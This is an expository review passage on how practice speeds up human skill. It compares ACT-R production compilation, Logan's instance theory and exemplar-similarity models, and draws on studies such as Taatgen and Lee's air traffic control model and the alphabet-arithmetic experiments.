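Suppose each retrieval takes 300 milliseconds (an invented figure) and each rule takes 50, ACT-R's default. The original method uses three rules and two retrievals, so it takes 750 milliseconds. After the first merger it takes 400, and after the second it takes 50. A person with all of these rules would add 1, 2 and 7 in 400 milliseconds, because Rule 1&2 still applies, but would need 750 for 9, 3 and 4.

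In ACT-R, practice compiles general rules into more specific ones, some of which cover a single item. Taatgen and Lee infer that people acquire such rules only for situations that occur often. A person probably has a rule for 1, 2 and 3 but not for 9, 3 and 4. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) notes that compilation removes retrievals from memory but not interactions with the environment. For example, an air traffic controller who has to check the wind before choosing a runway can learn to do both faster, but still has to check.

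### How far a compiled rule reaches

Many compiled rules are much more general than the one for 1, 2 and 3. Taatgen and Lee give an example from a simplified air traffic control game, in which the player lands planes that are waiting in a list on the screen. The player has learned from the instructions that landing a plane begins with a look at an area called Hold Level 1, and knows that this area is at the bottom left. At first the player uses three general rules. The first requests the next instruction, the second requests the location that the instruction mentions, and the third moves the eyes there. Compilation writes both facts into a single rule:

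- IF you have to land a plane, THEN move your eyes to the bottom left of the screen.

This rule is more specific than its parent rules, which could follow instructions for any task. But it works for every plane, including types the player has never landed, because the two facts are true of every landing in the game. It would fail if the designers moved the list to the top of the screen, because the player no longer looks up its location.

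Compilation can also produce a rule that is too general. Suppose that a player has once landed a DC-10 on the short runway, and uses the general strategy of recalling a similar success and repeating what worked. If compilation writes that memory into the strategy, the result is:

- IF you have to land a DC-10, THEN use the short runway.

Under the full rules of the game, given in *Multitasking as Skill Acquisition* (Lee and Taatgen, 2002), a DC-10 may use the short runway only if the runway is dry or wet and the wind is below 40 knots. In a stronger wind, a player who follows the compiled rule breaks the rules of the game and loses ten points. Taatgen and Lee attribute the error to the strategy of relying on old experiences, not to compilation itself. That is a fair account of the error's origin, but compilation may make the error harder to avoid, because the player no longer searches memory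 on a windy day, when a search might have turned up a different landing.

The error can also stay hidden throughout practice. In one experiment with the game, the runways were always dry and the wind never rose above 20 knots. Under those conditions every plane except a 747 is allowed to use the short runway, so a player with the faulty rule would never lose a point because of it.

Using a single example as a pattern can also produce a rule that is usually right. Taatgen and Anderson (2002), in *Why do children learn to say “Broke”?*, first demonstrated production compilation on the English past tense. Children often say "broke" correctly at first, then go through a period of saying "breaked", and later return to "broke". The model starts with general strategies, such as recalling a verb's past tense or forming it by analogy with another verb. Compiling the analogy with one regular example,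 such as "walked", can produce a rule that adds -ed to any verb. This rule works for most verbs but also produces "breaked". The same mechanism, applied to the memory of "broke", produces a rule for that verb alone. Taatgen and Anderson reproduced the children's sequence without correcting the model's mistakes or suddenly enlarging its vocabulary, both of which earlier models had needed.

### How a new rule replaces its parents

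The parent rules remain available after compilation, and the compiled rule does not immediately fire in their place. ACT-R gives each rule a utility, an estimate of how worthwhile it is to use. In the version that Taatgen and Lee used, the estimate depends on how likely the rule is to lead to the goal and how long this will take. When several rules match, the one with the highest utility usually fires, but the choice is noisy, so others occasionally fire instead.

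New rules start at a disadvantage. *Proceduralization in ACT-R*, a set of notes on an early version of the mechanism, describes an extra cost that the program added to each new rule. In the version that *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* describes, a new rule starts with a low utility, which rises each time compilation produces the same rule again. The usual formula is

new utility = old utility + α × (parent's utility − old utility)

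The new rule starts at 0, and the learning rate α is normally 0.2. If the parent's utility is 10, the new rule's utility is 2.0 after compilation has re-created it once, 6.7 after five times and 8.9 after ten. Its chance of firing in place of the parent is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(gap/s))

The gap is the difference between the two utilities, and s is the amount of noise. With s set to 1, the new rule has about a 4% chance of firing after five re-creations and a 25% chance after ten.

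Re-creation alone can only raise the new rule's utility to that of its parent. To exceed it, the new rule has to fire and succeed. When the person reaches the goal, each rule that contributed receives a reward, which ACT-R reduces by the time since the rule fired. The merged rule reaches the goal sooner, so its reward is larger and its utility eventually exceeds the parent's. A rule that doesn't lead to the goal receives less reward and is selected less often.

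This gradual takeover explains why a rule for adding 9, 3 and 4 is unlikely to matter. The person would have to add those three numbers many times before the rule had much chance of firing. The gradual takeover also gives some protection against faulty rules, but only if the faults show up during practice. The DC-10 rule would gain a high utility over weeks of fair weather, so the player would still strongly prefer it at the start of a windy day.

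### A model of learning to land planes

Taatgen and Lee tested production compilation on the full air traffic control game, which Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman had developed to study how people learn complex tasks. A new plane joins the queue about every seven seconds. The player moves planes from the queue into 12 holding positions on three levels, and can land them on one of four runways only from the lowest level. Each plane has four to six minutes of fuel and takes 15 seconds to clear the runway. The player earns 50 points for each landing and loses 100 for each crash.

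The model began with general rules for following instructions, moving its gaze and pressing keys, along with a list of facts about what to do. It had no rules specific to the game. Landing a plane on the long runway, for instance, took ten instructions, such as "press Enter" and "look at the wind direction". At first the model retrieved these one at a time. Compilation then produced shortcuts, including a rule that pressed Enter and looked at the wind direction without retrieving an instruction in between.

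Taatgen and Lee ran the model five times and compared its average performance with that of 65 college students over their first ten trials of ten minutes each. They measured the fit with r², which shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together and has a maximum of 1. It was 0.97 for the number of planes landed, 0.98 for the time needed to land a plane, 0.91 for the time needed to take a plane from the queue, and 0.87 for the times between individual keystrokes during a landing. They left all of ACT-R's numerical settings at their default values rather than adjusting them to fit the students.

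However, the model's times could be wrong even when r² was high. For taking planes from the queue, r² was 0.91, but the model was slower than the students on every trial except the first. It was also much slower at moving planes between levels, because its strategy required it to check first whether it could land one. Any two learning curves that drop steeply and then level off will produce a fairly high r² over ten trials.

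The model also started with more knowledge than the students, which is probably why it landed more planes on the first few trials. It was given the layout of the screen and a reasonable plan, while the students had to work out some of this as they played. Taatgen and Lee could have hidden the discrepancy by slowing down the model's memory, but they decided against it because memory speed was not the real cause.

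The model's behaviour also changed in a less expected way. At first it took one plane from the queue and landed it before taking the next. Later it kept the lowest holding level full and landed planes whenever a runway was free, as some people also learn to do. This change did not require a new strategy in the model, because once it worked faster, it took in planes faster than it could land them.

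Lee and Taatgen revised the model to show how practice helps people do two things at once. As long as each step requires an instruction from memory, memory is almost always busy and a second task has to wait. Compilation removes many of those retrievals, leaving gaps for the second task. Once the relevant steps had become automatic, the revised model checked the wind display while the cursor was moving instead of at a fixed point in the landing procedure. It matched much more closely how soon students landed a plane in the new direction after the wind changed, but was only slightly better at predicting how many planes they landed. The model's performance stopped improving after the tenth trial, when the students were still getting better.

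The models show that compiling instructions is enough to produce much of the improvement people make in a fairly complex task, but not that people actually improve this way. Taatgen and Lee expected learning from remembered landings to play a part, and an earlier model of Taatgen's had included it, but they left it out of these models. A model that included it might have fit the students' results just as well.

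### Carrying a skill over to new tasks

Production compilation explains how people become faster, but Taatgen came to think it did not explain why they also become more flexible. In the original model of the game, each instruction named the step that had to come before it, and the compiled rules kept this fixed order. A player who had learned to check the wind only after selecting a plane would have no rule for checking it at any other time.

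Taatgen's solution was to give each instruction conditions instead of a position in a list. For example, a player might be told to check the wind whenever its direction is unknown. A player who is interrupted, or who finds a step unnecessary, can then continue from the current situation. Taatgen summarized the idea as the minimal control principle, according to which people organize their knowledge of a task so that they keep track of as little as possible and let the situation prompt the next action. In 2008 he and his colleagues tested the idea by teaching people to program an aircraft's flight computer. People who learned what each action required and achieved handled new problems better than people who learned lists of steps. The compilation mechanism was the same for both groups, but how well they handled new problems depended on the form of the instructions they started from.

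Mark Singley and Anderson had explained transfer between skills by counting the production rules the skills share. On that view, a rule about letters cannot help with a task about numbers, even if both tasks require the same sequence of operations. In 2013 Taatgen broke rules down into much smaller elements, each of which copies one piece of information from one place to another or compares two pieces, regardless of content. Practice first combines these elements into larger units that are still not tied to any particular content, so a person can reuse them in another task. For example, counting through the alphabet and counting through the months of the year could share a unit that moves to the next item and compares the count with a target.

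This removes the earlier restriction that compilation can only make rules more specific, so practice on one task now produces general units as well as specialized rules. In models of two older experiments, on learning text editors and on arithmetic procedures, Taatgen's theory predicted the amount of transfer better than counting shared rules did. He also applied it to reports that training in working memory or task switching improves performance on tasks that look quite different. The evidence for such distant transfer is weaker. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed studies of working memory training in 2016 and found no convincing evidence that it improves abilities such as reasoning or reading comprehension. The experiments on text editors and arithmetic procedures, where earlier practice clearly helped, therefore support the theory better.

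## What each account predicts for new inputs

A stored answer and a compiled rule can be equally fast on practised items, so researchers use new inputs to tell them apart. An input can be new in several ways. A letter sum may be unlike any practised sum, or it may differ from one by a single step. It may reverse a practised fact, or come after the rules have changed. The two accounts make different predictions for some of these cases and the same predictions for others.

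### Four things a practised person may have

After weeks of letter sums, an adult may have one or more of the following:

- Exact stored items: answers that come to mind only when the same sum reappears.
- Stored items used by similarity: answers that also come to mind for sums that resemble the practised ones.
- A rule with variables: a fast method with open places for any letter and any digit.
- The old algorithm: the slow counting of the first day, no better than it was.

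Stored answers never cover every sum, so the table below assumes that people who rely on them go back to counting when they can't recall an answer.

Suppose the adult has practised C + 4 = G and other sums from the early part of the alphabet. R + 5 = W is a new sum unlike any of them. C + 5 = H is also new but close to a practised one. The reverse question is which letter comes four before G. For the changed rule, the experimenter tells the adult to skip vowels when counting, so C + 4 now makes H (D, F, G, H) and R + 5 makes X.

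| What the person has | Unlike any practised item (R + 5) | Close to a practised item (C + 5) | Reverse question (four before G) | Changed rule (skip vowels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stored items | Slow; a beginner's accuracy; miscounts, such as V for W | Slow; a beginner's accuracy; miscounts | Slow; miscounts | Practised sums fast but wrong, with the old answers; new sums slow and mostly right |
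| Stored items used by similarity | Slow; a beginner's accuracy; miscounts | Fast but often wrong, with the neighbour's answer (G for H) | Possibly fast, if G and 4 bring back the practised sum; errors come from similar sums | Old answers on practised sums and on sums close to them |
| Rule with variables | As fast and accurate as practised sums | As fast and accurate as practised sums | Slow; may count the wrong way (K for C) | The old method's answers on all sums, practised or not, until the rule changes |
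| Old algorithm | Slow, and slower for larger digits; miscounts | Slow; miscounts | Slow; miscounts | Slow; mostly right; sometimes counts a vowel by mistake |

In an invented example, a beginner needs 1 second plus half a second for each letter counted, so C + 4 takes 3 seconds. After practice, Ana remembers the answer and gives it in 1.4 seconds. Ben has compiled a faster way of counting, which takes 0.6 seconds plus 0.2 for each letter, so he also answers in 1.4 seconds. Nobody could tell from this sum alone that they use different methods.

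On R + 5, Ana has to count, as she did on the first day, and takes 3.5 seconds, while Ben takes 1.6. On C + 5, Ben again takes 1.6 seconds. If Ana's memory requires an exact match, she takes 3.5 seconds and says H. If it works by similarity, she may wrongly say G, almost as quickly as she did for C + 4. On the reverse question, Ben loses his advantage because his rule only counts forward. Ana may do better, but only if she can recall the old sum from its answer.

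When vowels must be skipped, both are likely to say G for C + 4 at first. On R + 5, however, Ana has no old answer to recall, so she counts carefully and correctly says X, while Ben applies his old rule and says W. Ben's skill is more general, so he makes errors on more sums, including some that neither of them has practised. Once he has changed his rule, he should improve on all the sums together, while Ana has to replace her answers one at a time. Logan's instances include the person's goal, though, so if Ana treats counting without vowels as a different task, her old answers may not come to mind, and she will be slow instead of wrong.

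### Why the 1988 theory has no similarity

In Logan's 1988 theory, a memory of C + 4 has no effect on C + 5. This simplification keeps the mathematics manageable. Retrieval time falls as a power of n, the number of memories of one stimulus, because those memories all have the same distribution of retrieval times. If memories of similar stimuli also joined the race, the speed on C + 5 would depend on how often the person had seen each related sum and how closely that sum resembled C + 5.

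Exact matching also makes it safe to rely on the fastest memory. If the person has always answered C + 4 correctly, every memory of it contains the answer G, so it does not matter which one wins the race. If memories of other sums can also enter the race, the winner may contain the wrong answer. A theory that allows retrieval by similarity therefore needs a way to settle conflicts between memories.

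Dot patterns are convenient for studying similarity because researchers can move the dots slightly to make a similar pattern with the same number. In 1993 Mary Lassaline and Logan showed four people patterns of six to eleven dots and had them report the number, repeating the patterns over 13 sessions. At first each additional dot took extra time to count, but after practice people answered as quickly for eleven dots as for six.

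Speelman and Shadbolt (2018), in *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity*, found a similar change within an hour. Their 34 participants saw six patterns 90 times each. Each extra dot added about 230 milliseconds to response times in the first fifth of the trials, 139 in the second and 66 in the third. Telling half the participants beforehand that the patterns would repeat made no reliable difference, although the data were too weak to rule one out. Each number had only one pattern, so participants may have learned to recognize a pattern from a few of its dots.

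Thomas Palmeri used the same task in 1997 to test whether similar patterns help. In all three of his experiments, the patterns again had six to eleven dots, and after several days of practice the number of dots no longer affected response times. In Experiment 1, people then judged new patterns, and they were faster the more a new pattern resembled one they had practiced. In Experiment 2, performance became automatic sooner when patterns with the same number of dots looked alike. In Experiment 3, it took longer to become automatic when patterns with different numbers of dots looked alike.

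A memory that requires exact matches predicts none of these effects. A better method of counting doesn't predict them either, because it should work equally well however similar the arrangements are. Palmeri's results are therefore good evidence that people store items and respond to new ones by their similarity to those stored, at least with visual patterns. This conclusion may not extend to letter sums, because it is less obvious whether people experience C + 4 and C + 5 as alike.

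### The exemplar-based random walk

To explain such results, Robert Nosofsky and Palmeri combined Logan's race with Nosofsky's earlier theory of how people sort objects into categories. Palmeri, in *An Exemplar-Based Random Walk Model of Perceptual Categorization*, describes the stored examples, or exemplars, as points in a space. Objects that seem alike to people are close together in it, and similarity falls with distance:

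similarity = exp(−c × distance)

With c set to 1, similarity is 1 for an identical exemplar, 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.05 at 3. Similarity falls faster with distance when c is larger. If c is very large, only identical exemplars have any effect, as in the 1988 theory, which required exact matches.

The exemplars race to be retrieved, at rates that depend on their similarity to the object. Each winner moves a tally one step toward its own answer, and the races repeat until one answer is far enough ahead. This tally is the random walk in the model's name, because it can move back and forth before it reaches a limit.

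Take a choice between 7 and 8 dots. Let S₇ be the summed similarity of all the stored 7-dot exemplars to the pattern on the screen, and S₈ the same for the 8-dot exemplars. If retrieval times are exponential, then

chance that a step favours 7 = S₇ / (S₇ + S₈)

mean time per step = 1 / (S₇ + S₈)

The full model also adds a constant time to each step. Suppose a person has seen one 7-dot pattern and one 8-dot pattern 20 times each, the two patterns are 4 units apart, and c is 1. An identical exemplar finishes at a rate of one per second, and an answer needs a lead of three. When the old 7-dot pattern appears, S₇ is 20 and S₈ is 20 × e^(−4), or 0.37. About 98% of the steps favour 7, and the person decides after 3.1 steps on average, in about 0.15 seconds.

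Suppose that a new pattern has 8 dots but is 1 unit from the old 7-dot pattern and 3 units from the old 8-dot one. S₇ is 7.4 and S₈ is 1.0, so 88% of the steps favour 7. The decision takes 3.9 steps on average, or about 0.47 seconds, and the person wrongly answers 7 from memory more than 99% of the time. Waiting for a lead of three prevents errors from an occasional wrong retrieval, but it makes errors more likely when most steps favour the wrong answer. Further practice with the two old patterns doesn't help, because doubling the number of exemplars doubles both sums, and the person makes the same error in half the time. Only counting could prevent the error, and counting eight dots takes much longer than half a second.

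The model explains Palmeri's other results in the same way. Similar patterns with the same number speed up the decision by adding to the sum for the right answer, while those with different numbers add to the sum for a wrong answer and make the tally move back and forth. In *Effects of similarity and practice on speeded classification response times and accuracies*, Nosofsky and Alfonso-Reese (1999) had people categorize objects as fast as they could without making errors. The model closely fit both the average response times and the accuracy for individual objects.

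In 2002 Logan included similarity in a broader theory of attention and memory. It combined the random walk with Claus Bundesen's theory of visual attention, in which objects compete to be categorized. The evidence that object x belongs to category i is

v(x, i) = η(x, i) × β(i) × w(x) / Σw

Here η is the object's similarity to stored members of the category, β is the person's readiness to use that category, and the last term is the object's share of attention. Logan's later theory therefore allows a practised person to answer some new items from memory.

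This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because a researcher can fit poor transfer to new items by choosing a large c and good transfer by choosing a small one. The theory still makes a risky prediction, because the same similarities must explain both speed and errors. If people answer new items quickly because those items resemble old ones, they should also make mistakes when the resemblance is misleading.

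### Transfer by shared rules

In rule theories, how well practice transfers to a new item depends less on how closely the item resembles practiced ones than on whether the same rules apply. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike argued that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. In their 1989 book *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*, Singley and Anderson took these elements to be production rules. On this account, someone who already knows six of the ten rules a new task needs has only four to learn. The predicted transfer also depends on how often the task uses each rule and how well the person has learned it.

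In one experiment, people who had never used a text editor practised for six days. Some began with a line editor, in which the user types commands to find and change one line at a time. They later switched to a second line editor with different commands, or to a screen editor, in which the user moves a cursor through the text. Practice with one line editor transferred almost completely to the other, but only partly to the screen editor. Practice at typing helped little.

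Remembered commands cannot explain the transfer between the line editors, because the commands were different. Singley and Anderson attributed it to shared rules for planning, such as finding the next correction on a marked-up page and deciding whether to replace a word or the whole line. But people who have used one editor also know facts about editing, such as what an editor can do and what a command is for, and these could also have helped. The experiment is therefore better evidence against exact stored items than for production rules.

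A count of shared rules also depends on how the researcher writes them. A rule containing one editor's specific command for deleting a line does not carry over to another editor, but the more general rule "give the command for deleting a line" does. Researchers can make transfer look larger or smaller by adding details to the rules or removing them, much as they can by adjusting c in a similarity model.

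### Knowing the rule and still following the neighbour

In 1991 Scott Allen and Lee Brooks tested whether a new item's resemblance to an old one could mislead people who knew a rule that always worked. They showed participants drawings of imaginary animals and told them that an animal was a "builder" if it had at least two of three features (long legs, an angular body and spots) and a "digger" otherwise. Participants practised on a small set of animals and then classified new ones, each of which closely resembled an old one.

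Participants made many more errors on a new animal when the similar old animal belonged to the other category. For example, an old animal with long legs, spots and a rounded body is a builder, but a new one that differs only in lacking spots has just one of the three features and is a digger. The resemblance is helpful when the old builder has all three features, because a new animal that lacks only the spots is still a builder. People who apply the rule alone have no reason to do worse on the misleading animals. Neither do people who combine the rule with exact memories, because neither kind of new animal has an exact match.

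So people can know a rule, intend to follow it and still answer as they did for a similar item. This fits the table's prediction for people who answer by similarity to stored items. It is weaker evidence against Anderson's theory of practised skill, because the participants were told the rule and used it only briefly, so they may not have compiled it. Someone who has applied a rule for weeks might be less easily misled.

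The effect also seems to require a very close resemblance. Thibaut and Gelaes, in *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule*, used animals from a related study by Glenn Regehr and Brooks. Once they controlled two confounding factors, the old animals no longer misled people. The effect returned when new animals matched old ones more closely in appearance. They concluded that overall resemblance is not enough to produce it. Finding no errors on C + 5 therefore wouldn't show that people never generalize from stored letter sums, because C + 4 may not be close enough.

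### Rules that look like memories, and memories that look like rules

Rules and stored items can behave identically, although the table treats them as different. For instance, ACT-R's compiled rule for adding 1, 2 and 3 applies to the same problem as a stored instance of that sum and gives the same answer.

Judging by similarity can also look like following a rule. Exemplar models usually give each feature a weight, so differences in some features count more than differences in others. If a person attends only to leg length, all long-legged animals have a distance of zero between them, whatever their bodies look like. Stored examples will then produce the same answers as the rule "long legs means builder". Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization*, showed that one exemplar model could account for many results that other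 researchers had explained with a separate system for rules or prototypes.

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, put the problem in a general form. Given any rule R, define the dissimilarity of two inputs like this:

D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and 1 otherwise

Judging by this kind of similarity gives the same results as following the rule, and any formula for similarity is itself a kind of rule. Hahn and Chater point out that this problem also arises in real experiments. A person could apply Allen and Brooks's rule as stated, or compare each animal with a typical builder that has all three features and accept any animal that shares at least two. Both methods would give the same answers, as would a very simple neural network.

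In their view, the difference lies in how a person uses stored information. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to a particular monkey, or use it to guess by similarity that gorillas like bananas too. The stored information is the same in both cases, so neither its content nor its format makes it a rule.

Hahn and Chater therefore look at how people match stored information to a new item. A rule requires a strict match, because its condition either holds or does not. Its condition is also more abstract than the item. "If it barks and is furry, it is a dog" leaves out size, colour and everything else about the animal. In a comparison with a stored instance, the match can be partial, and the instance is as detailed as the new item. These two distinctions give four combinations:

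| | Stored information as specific as the item | Stored information more abstract than the item |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | A "memory bank" of past items and answers | A rule |
| Partial match | Similarity to stored instances | Similarity to a prototype, or list of typical features |

The argument that rules and similarity are interchangeable fails. The artificial measure D is not graded, and it treats two inputs as identical whenever the rule gives them the same answer, so it does not measure similarity in any ordinary sense. A person can also compare things without having a stored formula for similarity.

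The 1988 version of Logan's instance theory belongs with the memory bank, because only an exact repetition retrieves an answer. A compiled rule that names every part of a problem belongs there too. Instance theory and Anderson's ACT-R therefore describe nearly the same thing when ACT-R's rules are at their most specific. For example, neither Ana's memory of C + 4 = G nor a rule that says "IF C + 4, THEN G" generalizes to any other problem.

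Some systems fall outside the classification. Hahn and Chater insist that a rule must exist as a representation that affects behaviour. Motorists who stop at red lights because they know the law meet this requirement, but planets do not, because they move in accordance with Newton's laws without representing them. By this criterion, a standard neural network trained by back-propagation, which adjusts its connections to reduce its errors, neither follows rules nor compares instances. It keeps no record of past inputs, and it does not match its connection weights against a new input. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, but this does not show that the network compares them, since similar rocks also make similar splashes when they fall into water.

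Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* derives both rules and similarity from Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs possible explanations by how well they predict the examples. Suppose a learner sees numbers drawn at random from an unknown set between 1 and 100. If the first is 16, the set might be the even numbers, the six powers of two from 2 to 64, or numbers near 16. Each power of two has a 1 in 6 chance of being drawn if the set is the powers of two and a 1 in 50 chance if it is the even numbers, so one example favours the powers of two by a factor of about 8. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the factor is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. The learner's guesses look like judgments of similarity while many hypotheses are plausible, and like applications of a rule once one hypothesis dominates.

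Pothos, in *The rules versus similarity distinction* (2005), placed rules and similarity on a single scale, where a rule is a comparison that uses only one or a few of an object's properties. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objected that this treats evidence for a rule as the definition of a rule. Responding to only a few properties may be a consequence of following a rule, but it does not identify the process that produced the response. The objection matters for accounts of practice because Ana and Ben can produce the same answers by different processes.

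### Predictions that still separate the accounts

Hahn and Chater found most of the usual tests less decisive than researchers had assumed. If people do worse on new items than on old ones, this counts against a rule that treats all items alike, but not against ACT-R, which predicts both general rules and special rules for common items. Successful transfer to unfamiliar materials is also ambiguous. People who have memorized strings of letters with a hidden grammar can later recognize the same grammar in strings of different letters, at least slightly better than chance. They may have learned rules, or they may have stored the strings in an abstract form, such as "the first letter repeats at the end".

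People can also pass some tests that change the rule without having a rule. If an experimenter swaps "true" and "false", people can succeed quickly by reversing whatever answer comes to mind. If the experimenter asks for the letter before the usual answer, Ana can remember G and step back to F. Skipping vowels is a better test because the correction varies from one sum to another. F + 2 still makes H, but C + 4 changes from G to H, and D + 6 changes from J to L.

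Extrapolation gives stronger evidence. In some experiments, people learn to hold down a button longer for larger shapes. If they relied on the most similar stored example, they would respond to a shape larger than any they had practiced with by repeating their longest practiced press. Instead, they press even longer. Hahn and Chater considered this strong evidence against similarity, but not proof of a rule, because a simple network with no stored rules could also extrapolate this way.

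They also suggested studying how errors spread when memory fails, which as far as they knew no one had tried. Someone who misremembers part of a rule should make systematic errors across the whole task. If Ben came to believe that the starting letter counts as one, all his answers would be one letter too early. But errors from misremembering one stored item should affect only that item and its close neighbours. Ana might wrongly remember that C + 4 makes F and still answer every other practised sum correctly.

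No single test decides between rules and similarity as general ideas, so Hahn and Chater recommended combining several. They also doubted that people rely on only one. Legal systems, for example, use both statutes and precedents, and Allen and Brooks's participants seem to have used the rule together with the animals they had seen earlier.

A stored instance is particularly hard to tell from a compiled rule that names one item. A benefit after a single encounter doesn't distinguish them, because although new ACT-R rules take over slowly, ACT-R's declarative memory can also store the answer the first time. Testing the fact in reverse is more promising, because a production rule works in only one direction and people can often recall a fact from either end. But an instance that includes the person's goal might also be easier to retrieve in the practised direction. Logan and Anderson disagree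 most clearly about sums like R + 5. If people answer these much faster than they did as beginners, and no practised sum resembles them, stored answers cannot be the whole explanation.

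## Alphabet arithmetic: remembered answers or faster counting?

Logan and Stuart Klapp had people practise sums like R + 5 with letters from one part of the alphabet, then switched them to another part. Logan described the experiment in 1988, and he and Klapp published it in full in 1991. Eight adults judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. Each person had ten letters, either A to J or K to T, and added 2, 3, 4 or 5 to them. Every sum had a true version and a false one with an answer one letter off, for 80 problems in all. Each problem appeared 72 times, six in each of 12 sessions.

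The digit in such a sum is the addend, and the addend slope is the extra response time for each additional letter a person has to count. Beginners usually need about a second plus 400 to 500 milliseconds per letter. People who remember the answers should have a slope near zero, because recalling that C + 5 = H takes no more steps than recalling that C + 2 = E.

Over the 12 sessions, the slope fell from 486 milliseconds to 45, and the remaining increase was no longer statistically significant. In session 13, each person worked with the ten letters they had not practised. Responses became much slower, and the slope rose to about 400 milliseconds. Logan concluded that the learning was item-based, because people who had become better at counting in general should also have counted faster from the new letters.

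The result rules out a general improvement in counting as the main reason for the speedup, but not an improvement in particular steps. Someone who practises with A to J moves from C to D hundreds of times but never from R to S. If practice speeds up the move from C to D, through compilation or in some other way, that benefit also disappears when the letters change. Sums that start at K could distinguish faster steps from stored answers, because a person trained on A to J has already passed from K to L and from L to M on the way to answers such as J + 5 = O. Faster steps should help more with K + 2 than with R + 2, while stored answers should help with neither.

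### The break at addend 5

Response times for addends 2, 3 and 4 followed power curves reasonably well. For addend 5, the curve broke at about the 24th presentation, at the end of the fourth session, and then fell more steeply. The typical error of Logan's power curve was 206 milliseconds for true equations with addend 5, compared with 59 for those with addend 2. Fitting separate curves before and after the break reduced the addend 5 error to 90 milliseconds.

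Logan's instance theory, strength theories and Anderson's early theory all predicted a continuous curve, so the break counted against all of them. Logan attributed the break to mnemonics. When he tried the task himself, he used the names of psychologists, remembering A + 5 = F as A. F. Sanders and G + 5 = L as Gordon Logan. These mnemonics also made the sums with addend 4 easier to learn.

Deliberate memorizing fits the broad idea that people move from an algorithm to memory. It fits the strict version of instance theory less well, because in that version practice does not change how memory works.

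### Slopes that stay above zero

In *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*, Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues noticed that the break also distorts the slope. By session 12, Logan and Klapp's participants answered faster with addend 5 than with addend 4. Suppose, with invented figures, that people take 1,000 milliseconds with addend 2, 1,125 with addend 3, 1,250 with addend 4 and 1,110 with addend 5. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 125 milliseconds per unit of addend through the first three points, but only about 45 through all four.

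The real figures were similar. Thevenot and colleagues estimated from the published graph that the slope without addend 5 was about 125 milliseconds a letter. Logan and Klapp had ruled out counting because nobody could go through the alphabet at 45 milliseconds a letter, but people recite letters silently at about 125 milliseconds each.

To test whether the earlier participants had just needed more practice, Thevenot and colleagues trained 19 students on the same letters and addends for 25 sessions, about twice as long. The slope for addends 2 to 4 fell from 536 milliseconds in the first session to 286 in the twelfth and 217 in the last. The drop after session 12 was not statistically reliable, though with 19 people a slow decline would be easy to miss.

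The averages also hid large differences between people. Six students, whom the researchers called breakers, became faster with addend 5 than with addend 4 and stayed that way. Three of them later showed a similar drop in response time at addend 4, as if they were memorizing the sums from the largest addend down. Another six, the non-breakers, never showed a drop, and their slope across all four addends was still 265 milliseconds at the end. The other seven showed the drop at some times but not at others.

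The largest addend may be special partly because some of its sums stand out. O is the correct answer to J + 5 and to no other sum in the set, so a person may learn to react to it without considering the rest of the equation. When Thevenot and colleagues left out J + 5 and its counterpart T + 5, the advantage of addend 5 over addend 4 in the last session shrank from 144 milliseconds to 92. They attributed the remaining advantage to deliberate memorizing, as Logan had. But deliberate memorizing cannot fully explain it either, because in another experiment by Logan and Klapp, people who memorized all the sums on purpose, with addends from 2 to 4, were still faster with addend 4 than with addend 3.

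In a second experiment, Thevenot and colleagues used addends from 2 to 6, and the drop moved from 5 to 6. So the drop occurs at the largest addend in the set, whatever its size. Of the 21 people in the analysis, seven were breakers, four were non-breakers and ten were inconsistent. The researchers had excluded three others whose slopes were flat from the first or second session, because the study was about how counting changes with practice. These three may well have memorized the sums fastest, so the remaining sample probably leans towards counting.

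### Saying the answer instead of judging it

People who only have to judge whether an equation is true can sometimes avoid both counting and remembering. A + 5 = B looks wrong at once because B comes straight after A. In *To Count or Not To Count, That's the Question*, Dewi Freitag (2022) therefore had people say the answer to questions like C + 3 = ? into a microphone. She analysed data from 17 adults, who practised eight letters with addends from 2 to 6. The table compares the slopes from all four experiments, in milliseconds per letter.

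| Experiment | People | Sessions | First session | Last session | Last session, without the largest addend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logan and Klapp, judging | 8 | 12 | 486 | 45 | about 125 |
| Thevenot and colleagues, judging, addends 2 to 5 | 19 | 25 | 472 | 108 | 217 |
| Thevenot and colleagues, judging, addends 2 to 6 | 21 | 12 | 441 | 163 | 236 |
| Dewi Freitag, saying the answer | 17 | 12 | 385 | 86 | 165 |

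Dewi Freitag concluded that the two tasks give similar results and that neither provides evidence of a general shift from counting to memory. The slopes support her, but the mix of participants was different, with ten breakers and only two non-breakers among the 17. On average, participants answered problems with the largest addend faster than those with the next largest as early as the third session. Thevenot and colleagues had described memorizing as the habit of a minority, but that does not seem true when people have to produce the answers themselves.

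In 1999 Jane Zbrodoff looked for a sign of counting that does not depend on the slope. A person who counts can reject A + 5 = E on reaching E, but has to count at least to F to reject A + 5 = G. She found that people rejected answers that came too early in the alphabet 401 milliseconds faster than answers that came too late. By day 13 the difference had disappeared, and she concluded that people had switched to memory.

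Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), in *Automatization through Practice*, objected that the first day's results did not fit either. People took longer to reject an answer one letter too early than to accept a correct one, even though they could have stopped counting sooner. This objection is not very strong, because people often take longer to reject false equations than to accept true ones in ordinary arithmetic too.

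Their other objection is better. In the last of 25 sessions, people rejected early answers faster than late ones by 167 milliseconds with addend 2 and 157 with addend 3. With addends 4 and 5, they rejected early answers more slowly, by 116 and 19 milliseconds. The average advantage was only 47 milliseconds, too small to be reliable, although addends 2 and 3 still showed a clear effect. The reversal occurred only in breakers, so averaging over people had again hidden a difference between those who memorized the largest sums and those who did not.

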